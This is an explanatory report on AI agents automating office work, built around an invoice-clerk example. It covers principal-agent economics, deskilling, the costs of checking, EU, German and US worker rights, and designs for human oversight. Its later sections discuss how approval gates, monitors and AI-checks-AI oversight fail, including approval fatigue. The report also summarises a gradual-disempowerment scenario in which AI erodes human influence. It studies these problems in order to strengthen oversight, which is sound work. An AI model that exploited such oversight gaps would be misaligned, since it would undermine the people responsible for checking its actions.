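How much this harms the clerk depends on how well the builder's choices suit the clerk. Suppose the builder's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the clerk as the clerk's own. Leaving aside the effort of learning, the clerk can then expect 96% of the best possible result when informed about 80% of decisions, and 87% when informed about 30% of them. If the builder's option is worth only half as much as the clerk's own, the figures are 89% and about 62% respectively.

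The model treats knowledge as all or nothing, although a clerk may understand the 2% tolerance and still miss the reversed condition. The formula also assumes that one party's chance of being informed doesn't depend on the other's, but an agent often learns the office's rules from the clerk, so a rule the clerk has forgotten may be missing from the agent's instructions too. Finally, the subordinate in the model wants personal benefits such as perks or a better career, whereas an agent that departs from the clerk's wishes is more likely to have misunderstood them.

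Keeping e at 0.9 is another simplification. In the original model, subordinates investigate more when the boss interferes less, because their proposals are more likely to succeed. If a human colleague had built the workflow, their e would therefore rise as the clerk's E fell. An AI agent's knowledge probably doesn't depend on how often the clerk overrules it, so a fixed e may suit an AI agent better than a person.

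Overload and urgency also increase the subordinate's real authority. An overloaded boss has too little time to investigate and endorses proposals that a better-informed boss would reject, much as people approve an agent's requests without reading them.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement similar to supervision. The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can reverse the decision later but will do so only if the decision does more harm than reversing it would. If recovering an overpayment from Harlow Ltd takes an hour of emails, the clerk will let small overcharges go, even though they would have rejected them at an approval gate.

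### Why workers hide their automations

Some workers in Anthropic's interviews kept quiet about what they had automated. According to Huxiu, two partners at a law firm called in an assistant named Mark about his use of AI. He feared for his job, but they wanted to know how he wrote his prompts, because the letters he drafted with AI were better than his colleagues'. Mark didn't want to share his method. At another company, an executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week it saved walking their dogs.

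A possible reason, based on Aghion and Tirole's model, is that a subordinate who helps the boss understand the options makes it more likely that the boss will choose. Let β be the value to the subordinate of the boss's favourite option, as a share of the value of their own favourite. The subordinate gains from telling the boss more only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, the boss's choice must be worth more than 90% of the subordinate's own choice to the subordinate. If the boss would fill the ten free hours with extra work, the boss's choice is worth much less than that to the subordinate.

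The result changes if the subordinate has the formal right to decide. They can then only gain from a well-informed boss, who can make suggestions but can't overrule them. The model therefore predicts that firms would hear about more automations if they let workers keep control of them, or at least keep some of the time saved. Anthropic's interviews illustrate this prediction but don't test it.

A worker who shares an automation usually can't keep control of it by claiming to own it. In the United States and Britain, employers normally own the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs, unless a contract says otherwise. It is less clear how copyright applies to steps that an AI agent wrote, but the firm may not need copyright to control the automation. The automation runs on the firm's account and connects to its systems, so an administrator can usually take it over or shut it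 down. The worker keeps the general know-how and could ask an agent to build something similar in a new job without taking the old firm's files or confidential data.

Writing down that know-how may weaken the clerk's bargaining position. If a replacement would need three months to learn which suppliers overcharge, which invoices look suspicious and whom to phone, the firm has a good reason to keep the clerk happy. The clerk's threat to leave is less effective if the workflow's instructions contain all of this and a replacement can start within a week.

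This may happen even if workers don't build a workflow. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) reports growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information, and describes systems that could listen to every meeting and chat.

Recording knowledge can also strengthen a worker's position. When a whole department relies on a clerk's workflow, everyone needs that clerk if it goes wrong. The workflow's instructions rarely capture everything the clerk knows. A replacement following them might know to phone new suppliers but not how to recognise a fraudster who answers.

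Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation, which suggests that judgement may keep its value better. Junior technical positions have also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, so people may have fewer chances to develop that judgement on the job. These findings don't measure the effect on pay. The interviews show that some workers fear what will happen if they share their methods, but not how often those fears come true.

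### Separating planning from doing

The employee who spoke of building a coffin was describing something close to the argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) that employers gain control over workers by separating the planning of work from its execution. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", had advised managers to gather what skilled workers knew, turn it into rules and give the workers detailed instructions. Workers who only follow instructions need less skill and are easier to replace.

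Braverman applied the argument to offices as well as factories. *Defending Marx and Braverman* emphasises his view that much white-collar work was going through the same changes as manual work. In the accounts office, the director's staff would ask the clerk how to match invoices and put the answers into a workflow. The clerk would then be left to clear the exceptions by following a script.

The debate over the book was so heated that it became known as "Bravermania", according to *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis*. Critics objected that Braverman compared modern work with that of early craft workers, although many people never had a craft to lose. They also said that he paid too little attention to workers' resistance and to the skilled jobs that new technology creates. The economist Andrew Friedman argued that employers don't always want as much control as possible, and that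 they often give skilled staff "responsible autonomy" because workers with some freedom may be more cooperative.

Some of the criticism rests on a misreading. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that many readers reduced the book to the claim that capitalism steadily makes work simpler and more menial, which Braverman himself considered an oversimplification.

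Worker-built automation suggests another reply, that agents can reunite planning and doing. The inspector who built the filtration monitor decided what it should measure and then used it. Usage data suggest that people who direct coding agents keep most of the planning. *Anthropic Research Shows Claude AI Boosts Non-Coders' Productivity* (Bishop, 2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

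This supports the reply only in part. The sessions show how much people decide when they direct an agent themselves, but they are weak evidence about staff who receive a workflow from their managers. Some decisions about how to do a task also matter more than they seem to. For example, the 2% tolerance in the clerk's workflow determines which overcharges the firm pays.

Planning and doing the work may also be reunited only temporarily. Once the finance department makes everyone use one clerk's workflow, the separation Braverman described returns, but now between the clerk who designed the workflow and the colleagues who have to follow it.

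### What checking costs an employer

Whether managers or workers build the workflow, the firm must still decide how much of the output to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models automation in terms of two costs. In the model, the cost of getting AI to do a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on people's time and experience. As a result, the gap widens between what agents can do and what people can afford to check.

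To see how this could affect the accounts office, suppose the clerk's time costs 40p a minute and running the workflow costs 20p an invoice. Suppose also that matching an invoice by hand takes six minutes and checking the workflow's match takes four.

- Matching by hand costs £2.40.
- Running the workflow and checking every invoice costs £1.80.
- If the running cost falls by 90%, to 2p, the total falls only to £1.62.

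Cheaper AI would barely reduce the cost now, because £1.60 of it is the clerk's time. The only way left to save much is to check fewer invoices. Checking one in ten would bring the cost down to 18p.

Now suppose the reversed condition is still in the workflow, and two invoices in every 100 overcharge the firm by £100 each. That is an average of £2 per invoice. If careful checking catches every overcharge it sees, the comparison looks like this:

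| Cost per invoice | Running and labour | Missed overcharges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by hand | £2.40 | £0 | £2.40 |
| Automated, every invoice checked | £1.62 | £0 | £1.62 |
| Automated, one in ten checked | £0.18 | £1.80 | £1.98 |

Checking every invoice is cheapest overall, but an employer who sees only the first column will check one in ten. The loss would continue until a check found an overcharge and somebody repaired the condition. If the workflow had no such fault, checking every invoice would waste £1.44 each time. To choose sensibly, the employer needs to estimate how often the workflow goes wrong, which requires some careful checking.

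Employers can also use a second AI model for checking, as the software company that doubled its developers' output increasingly did. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems may share the same blind spots. But human reviewers have blind spots too, and in Anthropic's experiment the automated checker caught far more dangerous commands than people did. A firm that refuses to use AI checks may therefore end up with less effective checking.

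Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude followed automation patterns, which often included delegating full tasks. That figure comes from Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, so it probably overstates how much they automate overall. It also doesn't measure how carefully they checked the results.

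A shortage of staff sometimes stops a project. According to Huxiu, an equipment maker that Anthropic interviewed found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but abandoned the idea because its staff couldn't support customers in all of them.

Catalini and colleagues expect work to be automated more readily when its results are easy to measure, whether or not it is skilled. They expect value to move to what remains scarce, such as reliable information for checking results and the ability to insure against bad ones. This is more encouraging for the clerk than Braverman's theory, because knowing what a suspicious invoice looks like would become more valuable once matching was automated. But the clerk benefits only if the employer pays for that knowledge, and the document reviewers' managers wanted twice as much checking in the same working day.

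### What happens if firms need fewer workers?

A clerk who dislikes how the office runs has some influence because the firm needs somebody to process its invoices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this point to society as a whole. It argues that small improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, the state and culture until people can no longer recover it, even without a sudden takeover or openly hostile AI.

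As it bears on labour, the argument goes like this:

1. Companies and governments depend on people to do work, pay taxes and buy goods, which gives them a reason to look after people's interests.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work, and competition pushes organisations to use it. A firm that holds back risks losing business to one that doesn't.
3. As organisations need people less, workers lose income and the power to withhold their labour.
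4. People who have lost that influence find it harder to change the institutions that took it away.

Each firm's decision to automate can be reasonable by itself, but together these decisions can cause harm that nobody intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an extreme case in which people have no economically viable jobs and can't afford to meet their basic needs. Because no single AI system or event causes the harm, the paper places much of the remedy outside AI development, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

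*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who see their influence shrinking may strike, vote for restrictions or boycott certain companies, and any of these could slow the process.

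Another objection is that people can have influence without being needed as workers. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments take notice of them because they vote. A state could also tax the owners of AI systems and distribute the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such protections have only existed in economies that needed most people's work, and may weaken in one that doesn't. This is untested, because no country has run its economy mostly without human labour.

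The companies Anthropic interviewed offer limited evidence about the first steps. Cuts in hiring were widespread, and six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need four times as many staff on average. But the people a firm doesn't hire may be free to work elsewhere. The reviewers who refused to double their workload also had some bargaining power left, because their employer needed them to use the tool.

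Even if the argument is right, people could keep their formal authority. Directors would still approve budgets and voters would still elect governments, just as the clerk still has permission to change the whole workflow despite understanding only 30% of it.

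## Legal and bargaining rights over workplace automation

A clerk's permission to edit an invoice workflow is a setting that an administrator can remove. Rights set by law or a collective agreement are harder to take away, but they vary in strength. If workers have a right to be informed, the employer must tell them about a system. If they have a right to be consulted, the employer must also hear their views, but can then disregard those views. A right to contest a decision lets a worker have a particular result, such as a suspension, reviewed. Only a veto lets workers stop a system, and few workers have one.

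### What overseers must be able to do

The European Union's AI Act applies its most detailed requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include some that employers use to manage staff. The supplier of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

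- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 mostly gives overseers power over a single run. An overseer can reject a scheduling system's choice for Friday night, but the article doesn't entitle them to change the rule that will produce the same choice next Friday. The law firm DLA Piper advises recording overrides and using patterns of disagreement to update a system's rules, which would give overseers more influence over how it works. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since people warned about AI mistakes still miss them.

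According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the overseers an employer appoints need competence, training, authority and support. The employer is otherwise free to organise its own staff, so it could appoint a shift manager as an overseer without asking the people on the shifts. Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

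That is only a right to be informed. Existing duties to consult workers continue alongside it, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* shows. Countries can also pass laws and encourage collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, under a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Employers don't have to follow these oversight rules yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Its stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly.

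| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work, with medical and safety exceptions | In force since February 2025 |
| Employers must support their staff's AI literacy | In force, but weakened in July 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems that manage workers | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Notice to workers before an employer uses such a system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

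The literacy duty covers AI systems of every risk level, so it could help the clerk. But the amended version requires employers only to take "measures to support" literacy, not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Some systems will be exempt from the oversight rules even after December 2027. A supplier that lawfully put a scheduling system on the market before that date can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. The supporting standards may also be late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards.

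### Paying invoices and ranking staff

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) normally classify a system for managing workers as high-risk if its purpose is to make decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance.

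One example is a scheduling system at a retail or logistics company. It ranks workers for each slot by their punctuality, how often they decline shifts, and their ratings from customers and managers, then gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts and less pay, so the system is high-risk. Requiring human approval wouldn't necessarily change that classification, because the guidelines also cover cases where a person formally decides but relies heavily on the system's output.

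By contrast, a system that allocates tasks only by workers' stated availability or by whether they have a forklift permit would generally fall outside the category.

The Commission's employment examples don't include an invoice workflow. The closest is a courier company's system that detects when a parcel has gone the wrong way and alerts only the employee in charge. The Commission places this system outside the high-risk category because it helps workers do their tasks and doesn't evaluate them. A workflow that sends mismatched invoices to the clerk does much the same.

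The invoice workflow could become part of performance evaluation without any change to how it pays suppliers. This would happen if its records showed how long each clerk takes to clear an exception and the finance director had an AI system use them to rate the clerks. The AI-generated morning report on error rates that one American supervisor used would probably raise the same legal issue in the EU.

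An employer that has an agent build a workflow for ranking staff may take on the legal duties of the system's provider as well as those of its user. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that an organisation using a high-risk system can also count as its provider. A manager's brief request to an agent could therefore make the firm responsible for designing and documenting human oversight.

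It isn't always clear whether an agent-built workflow is an AI system under the Act. The definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. If an agent writes fixed scheduling rules and ordinary software runs them, no person wrote the rules, but the software doesn't infer anything when it runs them.

This leaves a gap for ordinary office automation. The invoice workflow can take over much of the clerk's job and determine which overcharges the firm pays, yet the Act gives the clerk no right to hear about it in advance, stop it or see its rules. There is a reasonable case for this, since paying an invoice doesn't directly threaten anyone's livelihood and full compliance would be expensive for a small automation. But workers can lose skills and discretion to a workflow even if it never makes decisions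 about them.

### Decisions made by software alone

Data protection law gives workers some rights against automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Employers can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an employer relies on a contract or consent, the worker can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

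Employers can't avoid the rule just by having someone click "approve". In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that human involvement was more than symbolic when it deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily.

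If a scheduling system drops a worker from the rota, the worker could therefore have a claim, depending on how serious the effect was and what the manager did. The clerk would have no claim over the invoice workflow, because it makes decisions about suppliers' invoices, not about the clerk. The right also applies to individual decisions, so a successful challenge might restore one worker's shifts without changing the ranking rule.

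### Stronger rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives more detailed protection to people who find work through apps. It aims to improve conditions for more than 28 million people, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell describe a rebuttable presumption of employment and stricter requirements for automated monitoring.

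The directive goes further than the AI Act. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to explain important decisions and to review them, and it must answer a review request within two weeks. Platforms must also protect overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, including overriding the system. The AI Act would give no equivalent protection to a clerk who kept rejecting payments that the finance director wanted.

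EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Progress was slow. Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported in August that the main Czech provisions weren't due to take effect until January 2027. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported in May that Germany was still drafting its law and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. Delays matter because workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company and have to rely on national law.

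### What a German works council can block

The strongest rights over ordinary office automation often come from older laws on workplace representation. In Germany, employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them to the employer. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must inform the council in good time about planned working methods, including the use of AI, and discuss their effects on employees. If the council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

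The council also has a right of co-determination over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer needs its agreement. German courts apply this right to any technology that could monitor people, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. An invoice workflow that records who approved each payment, and when, would probably qualify.

If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can therefore block a system for a time, but the committee may later allow it. The council could use its bargaining right to insist that managers never use the approval records to rate clerks, but not to choose the 2% tolerance.

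Another limit appeared in a 2024 Hamburg case, in which a works council asked the labour court to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court refused, partly because the employer couldn't see the data in those accounts and so couldn't use them to monitor staff. A workflow on the firm's own account is different because administrators can usually see its records.

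At a German firm with a works council, the rights over the two workflows would look roughly like this:

| Right | Invoice workflow | System that ranks staff for shifts |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | The council, during planning | The council, during planning, and affected workers from December 2027 |
| To be consulted | The council | The council |
| To contest a decision | None for the clerk under the GDPR | The worker, if software alone made a decision with a significant effect |
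| To block the system | The council, if the workflow could monitor staff | The council, over monitoring and the timing of shifts |

Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council. Without one, the clerk would lose most of the rights listed in the invoice column.

### State laws and union contracts in the United States

The United States has no national equivalent of these rules, and state laws mostly concern decisions about workers. California's legislature passed a broad bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2025. It would have required employers to give notice of automated systems used for employment decisions, and barred them from relying solely on such systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools.

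At the start of 2026, the position in three leading states was as follows:

| State | Measure | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Privacy regulations requiring larger businesses to give notice of automated decisions about pay, work allocation, promotion or dismissal, with a right to opt out in some cases | Adopted, with compliance due by January 2027 |
| Illinois | Employers must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline, and must not use it in ways that discriminate | In force since 1 January 2026 |
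| Colorado | A wider law on AI in important decisions, including employment | Postponed from February to June 2026, with legislators still debating changes |

None of the three gives a clerk a say over how software matches invoices.

A union contract can give workers enforceable rights over workplace automation even where no law requires them. Journalists at the news organisation Politico had a contract that required 60 days' notice of AI that would significantly affect their jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by introducing AI-written live summaries and a tool that produced reports for subscribers.

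The agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI software, although studios could still use AI elsewhere. Few office workers can negotiate such terms, because only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

### Cost, delay and whether consultation helps

Employers mainly object that these rules cost money and slow them down. The EU accepted part of that argument when it postponed the high-risk rules and softened the literacy duty, which it said was especially burdensome for smaller firms. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments did too little, because they only gave the EU more time. German employers' associations have a similar complaint about co-determination, which can apply to routine software that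 nobody intends to use for monitoring.

Delaying an automation for consultation might cost an accounts office fairly little. In the earlier example, automating the matching while still checking every invoice saved 78p an invoice. At 100 invoices a week, a three-month consultation would cost the firm about £1,000 in lost savings. If a clerk mentioned the rule about phoning new suppliers during the consultation, and this prevented one large fraudulent payment, that could cover the cost. A firm automating thousands of invoices a day would lose far more by waiting, and a meeting at which nobody asked the clerk anything useful would do nothing to offset the loss.

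Evidence on the effects of consulting workers is limited, and little of it concerns AI agents. In *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), Lane, Williams and Broecke surveyed about 5,300 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology tended to report better results from AI, though the consultation may not have caused the difference.

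Employers worry that works councils slow the adoption of technology, and *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) found some support for this. In a 2016 survey, workplaces with councils generally had less digital technology, though councils seemed to encourage its adoption where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests that councils may favour technology that relieves their members of unpleasant work, but the survey doesn't show whether councils improved the systems that employers introduced.

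A broader review, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022), covers worker representation in works councils and on company boards. It found mostly zero or slightly positive effects on workers and firms, which counts against both predictions of serious economic harm and hopes of a large shift in power. One of its explanations is that the laws give workers little authority. Another is that workers in these countries already have considerable informal influence, so a formal right may add less than it would elsewhere.

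## Design choices that keep workers able to steer

A right to be consulted does little for a clerk who cannot read a workflow's rules, stop a payment or restore an earlier version. The people who build and run the workflow determine whether the clerk can do these things.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that developers should judge human oversight by how well people detect problems, intervene and recover, and by how much time and mental effort this takes. Having an approval button doesn't show that oversight works by these measures. Researchers have tested few designs this thoroughly, and much of the evidence comes from small groups who tried a prototype for about an hour.

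### Plans that workers can change midway

Workers often discover a missing requirement only after they have approved the plan and seen some results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) describes a document editor that lets scientific researchers change an agent's plan after work has started. The agent writes its plan as a list of steps in the researcher's document. The researcher can edit, add or delete steps, and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. They can also run one step at a time, correct its output and change the steps that follow.

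Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and a chat assistant with the same underlying agent for another. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with the chat assistant, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat assistant. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not reliably differ.

With Cocoa, people spent 34% of the session just inspecting output, compared with 54% with the chat assistant. They spent another 15% improving the output or doing steps themselves, while in the chat they spent 3% asking for corrections. They edited 28 of the 86 plan steps in Cocoa and reassigned 15. Most people assigned nearly every step to the agent, sometimes out of curiosity or because time was short. Seven participants then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially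 ones that required judgement.

Feng and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra steering produced better research, and a feeling of control can mislead, as it did in Yan's experiment. A clerk also can't redo a bad payment the way a researcher can rerun a disappointing literature search. For an accounts office, the most useful idea is probably assigning some steps to a person. If "phone the new supplier" is assigned to the clerk, the workflow can't pay until the clerk marks that step as done.

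### Software that guides instead of taking over

Another way to keep people involved is to automate only part of the task. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI assistants in Google Sheets and in Figma, a design program that none of the 20 participants had used before. Each participant tried both assistants. One tried to do the whole task from a typed request. The other automated repetitive steps when the user asked, and explained the rest with pictures of the relevant buttons.

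| | Automatic assistant | Guided assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Sheets task completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of the completed part | 12% | 82% |
| Share of the Figma task completed | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the completed part | 5% | 40% |
| Trial-and-error attempts, all participants | 192 | 89 |

Most participants felt more in control with the guided assistant (18 of 20 in Sheets and 16 in Figma), and 16 said it helped them learn. But six preferred full automation, mainly to save time, and some found the instructions for familiar steps too detailed.

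A current product would probably narrow these gaps. The researchers built the automatic assistant on GPT-4 and let it make mistakes typical of products at the time, such as colouring a whole spreadsheet instead of selected values. It could also fail when a request had several parts. The experiment therefore shows that guidance works better than unreliable automation, but not that it works better than an agent that gets the spreadsheet right. It also did not test what participants could do alone a week later.

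Guiding workers makes more sense while they build a workflow than while it runs. Walking the clerk through the 2% condition might add half an hour once, but guiding the clerk through every invoice would defeat the purpose of the automation.

### Approval gates for costly mistakes

People stop reading approval requests that come too often, so a workflow should ask for approval only before actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. For example, the agent must ask before uploading a file but can scroll down a page without asking. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a separate AI model decides whether the agent must ask. Users can also edit the plan, take over the browser and save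 a successful plan for reuse.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding explicitly how much oversight to require for each kind of action, including payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

In one test of Magentic-UI, an AI model played the user on 162 questions that could require web browsing and reading files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with the simulated user, which had notes on how to solve each task. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so part of the gain came from the simulated user giving the answers. Real users rarely have such notes, and the underlying model, GPT-4o, is now old.

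Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. They gave it a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five wanted to use it often. They liked being asked to approve payments and emails, but several thought approving an item for a shopping basket was unnecessary. Four wanted a third choice besides approving and rejecting.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that, in what appear to be the same sessions, people working with the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. They had editable plans, gates and the option to take over. The gates cover irreversible actions, and reading a price isn't one, so they couldn't prevent a mistake like a wrong ticket price.

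The spacing of checks matters too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people deal with agents' errors. Participants typically noticed a problem, looked for its cause, corrected it and had the agent redo the later work. The researchers built a model that places checks to minimise total expected time.

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a job has 12 one-minute steps, each with a 5% chance of error. A check takes one minute and catches any error, after which the agent repeats everything since the last check. If the user checks after every *k* steps:

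expected minutes = (12 ÷ *k*) × (*k* + 1) ÷ 0.95^*k*

The last term accounts for the probability, 0.95^*k*, that a block of *k* steps has no errors. On average, checking every step takes 25.3 minutes, checking every four steps takes 18.4, and checking only at the end takes 24.1.

In an experiment with 48 people, Zhou and colleagues found that checks placed by their model cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment didn't compare them with checking every step. The model also assumes that errors can be fixed by redoing work, which won't recover money sent to a fraudster. A high-risk payment therefore needs a gate even if the model would place the check later.

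According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a checkpoint must set a clear limit on the agent's authority, come at the right time, give the person an independent basis for judgement, and let them stop the action. A message asking a clerk to approve an order should therefore take the amount directly from the purchasing system, rather than rely on the agent's assurance that the amounts match.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how people and agents respond to websites designed to manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But supervision also took more mental effort, made people less aware of the manipulative designs and reduced their sense of control.

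### An agent that learns when to ask

Fixed gates don't suit everyone. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 software engineers, all but one with at least eight years' programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting past review, and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Yet most didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened.

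Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to learn when its user wants to be asked. Developers can set hard constraints, such as a ban on editing a certain folder, which the software enforces whatever the AI model decides. For other actions, a statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, its likely risk and whether the developer has approved similar changes before:

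score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₃*x*₁₃

Each *x* is a feature and each *b* is a weight that Hedwig adjusts after the developer's decisions. In a demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a list for later inspection, and those below 0.20 waited for the developer. A developer can also withdraw trust from one area of the program without resetting the rest.

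The researchers trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious and a permissive developer, then gave it two small tasks involving 11 changes. They compared it with Claude Code, which had written instructions describing the same preferences, and used another AI model to judge which changes needed approval. They haven't yet run a formal user study.

| Simulated developer | Changes needing approval | Hedwig asked about | Claude Code asked about |
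|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2 of the 4 |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig was safer for the cautious developer and more annoying for the permissive one. These are single runs, so they show that the idea can work but not how often.

Learning from approvals also has a serious weakness. Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that someone wants fewer check-ins, but Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, and approval fatigue may explain some of that. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners watch agents depends on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. An agent that learned from a busy week could therefore mistake haste for trust and check in even less. For the clerk, the ban on paying unconfirmed bank accounts should be a hard constraint that approvals can't loosen.

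### Readable rules and better trial runs

Automation software often shows a workflow as a diagram, which may not reveal mistakes well. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart, 52% with a short account linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took the longest to check, about nine minutes a task, compared with seven for the flowchart.

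The comparison is rough because people saw different tasks with each summary. But those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to that process. The researchers' final design, which built on the list, raised people's confidence most when they had missed an error.

A page of named rules would probably help the clerk more than a diagram alone. One entry might read "Hold if the invoice is more than 2% above or below the order", with the tolerance in an editable box and recent examples beside it. The software should generate the entry from the condition it runs, because a separately written summary could be wrong.

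Trial runs need similar care. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. A visible failure could prompt them to look more closely, but the effect didn't always last.

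The accounts office could therefore keep a set of test invoices that the workflow should hold, such as an overcharge, a duplicate and an invoice from a familiar supplier with a new bank account. After every change to the workflow, the software could run these invoices with payments switched off and block the new version if it approved any of them.

### Undo, alerts and a named owner

Version history records who changed a workflow, when and why, and lets people restore an earlier version. People who tried the Magentic-UI and Cocoa prototypes wanted something similar. Some Magentic-UI users asked to correct a completed step and rerun the task from there. Cocoa replaced outdated steps when it changed a plan, and some researchers who used it wanted to keep the old ones.

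Restoring an old version wouldn't have solved the clerk's problem, because the condition was reversed from the start. But if the software had recorded which version handled each invoice, the clerk could quickly have listed every payment the faulty condition approved. Version history can't recover money already paid, though. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when an agent takes irreversible actions. A delay before payment is a better safeguard, because the clerk can cancel during it.

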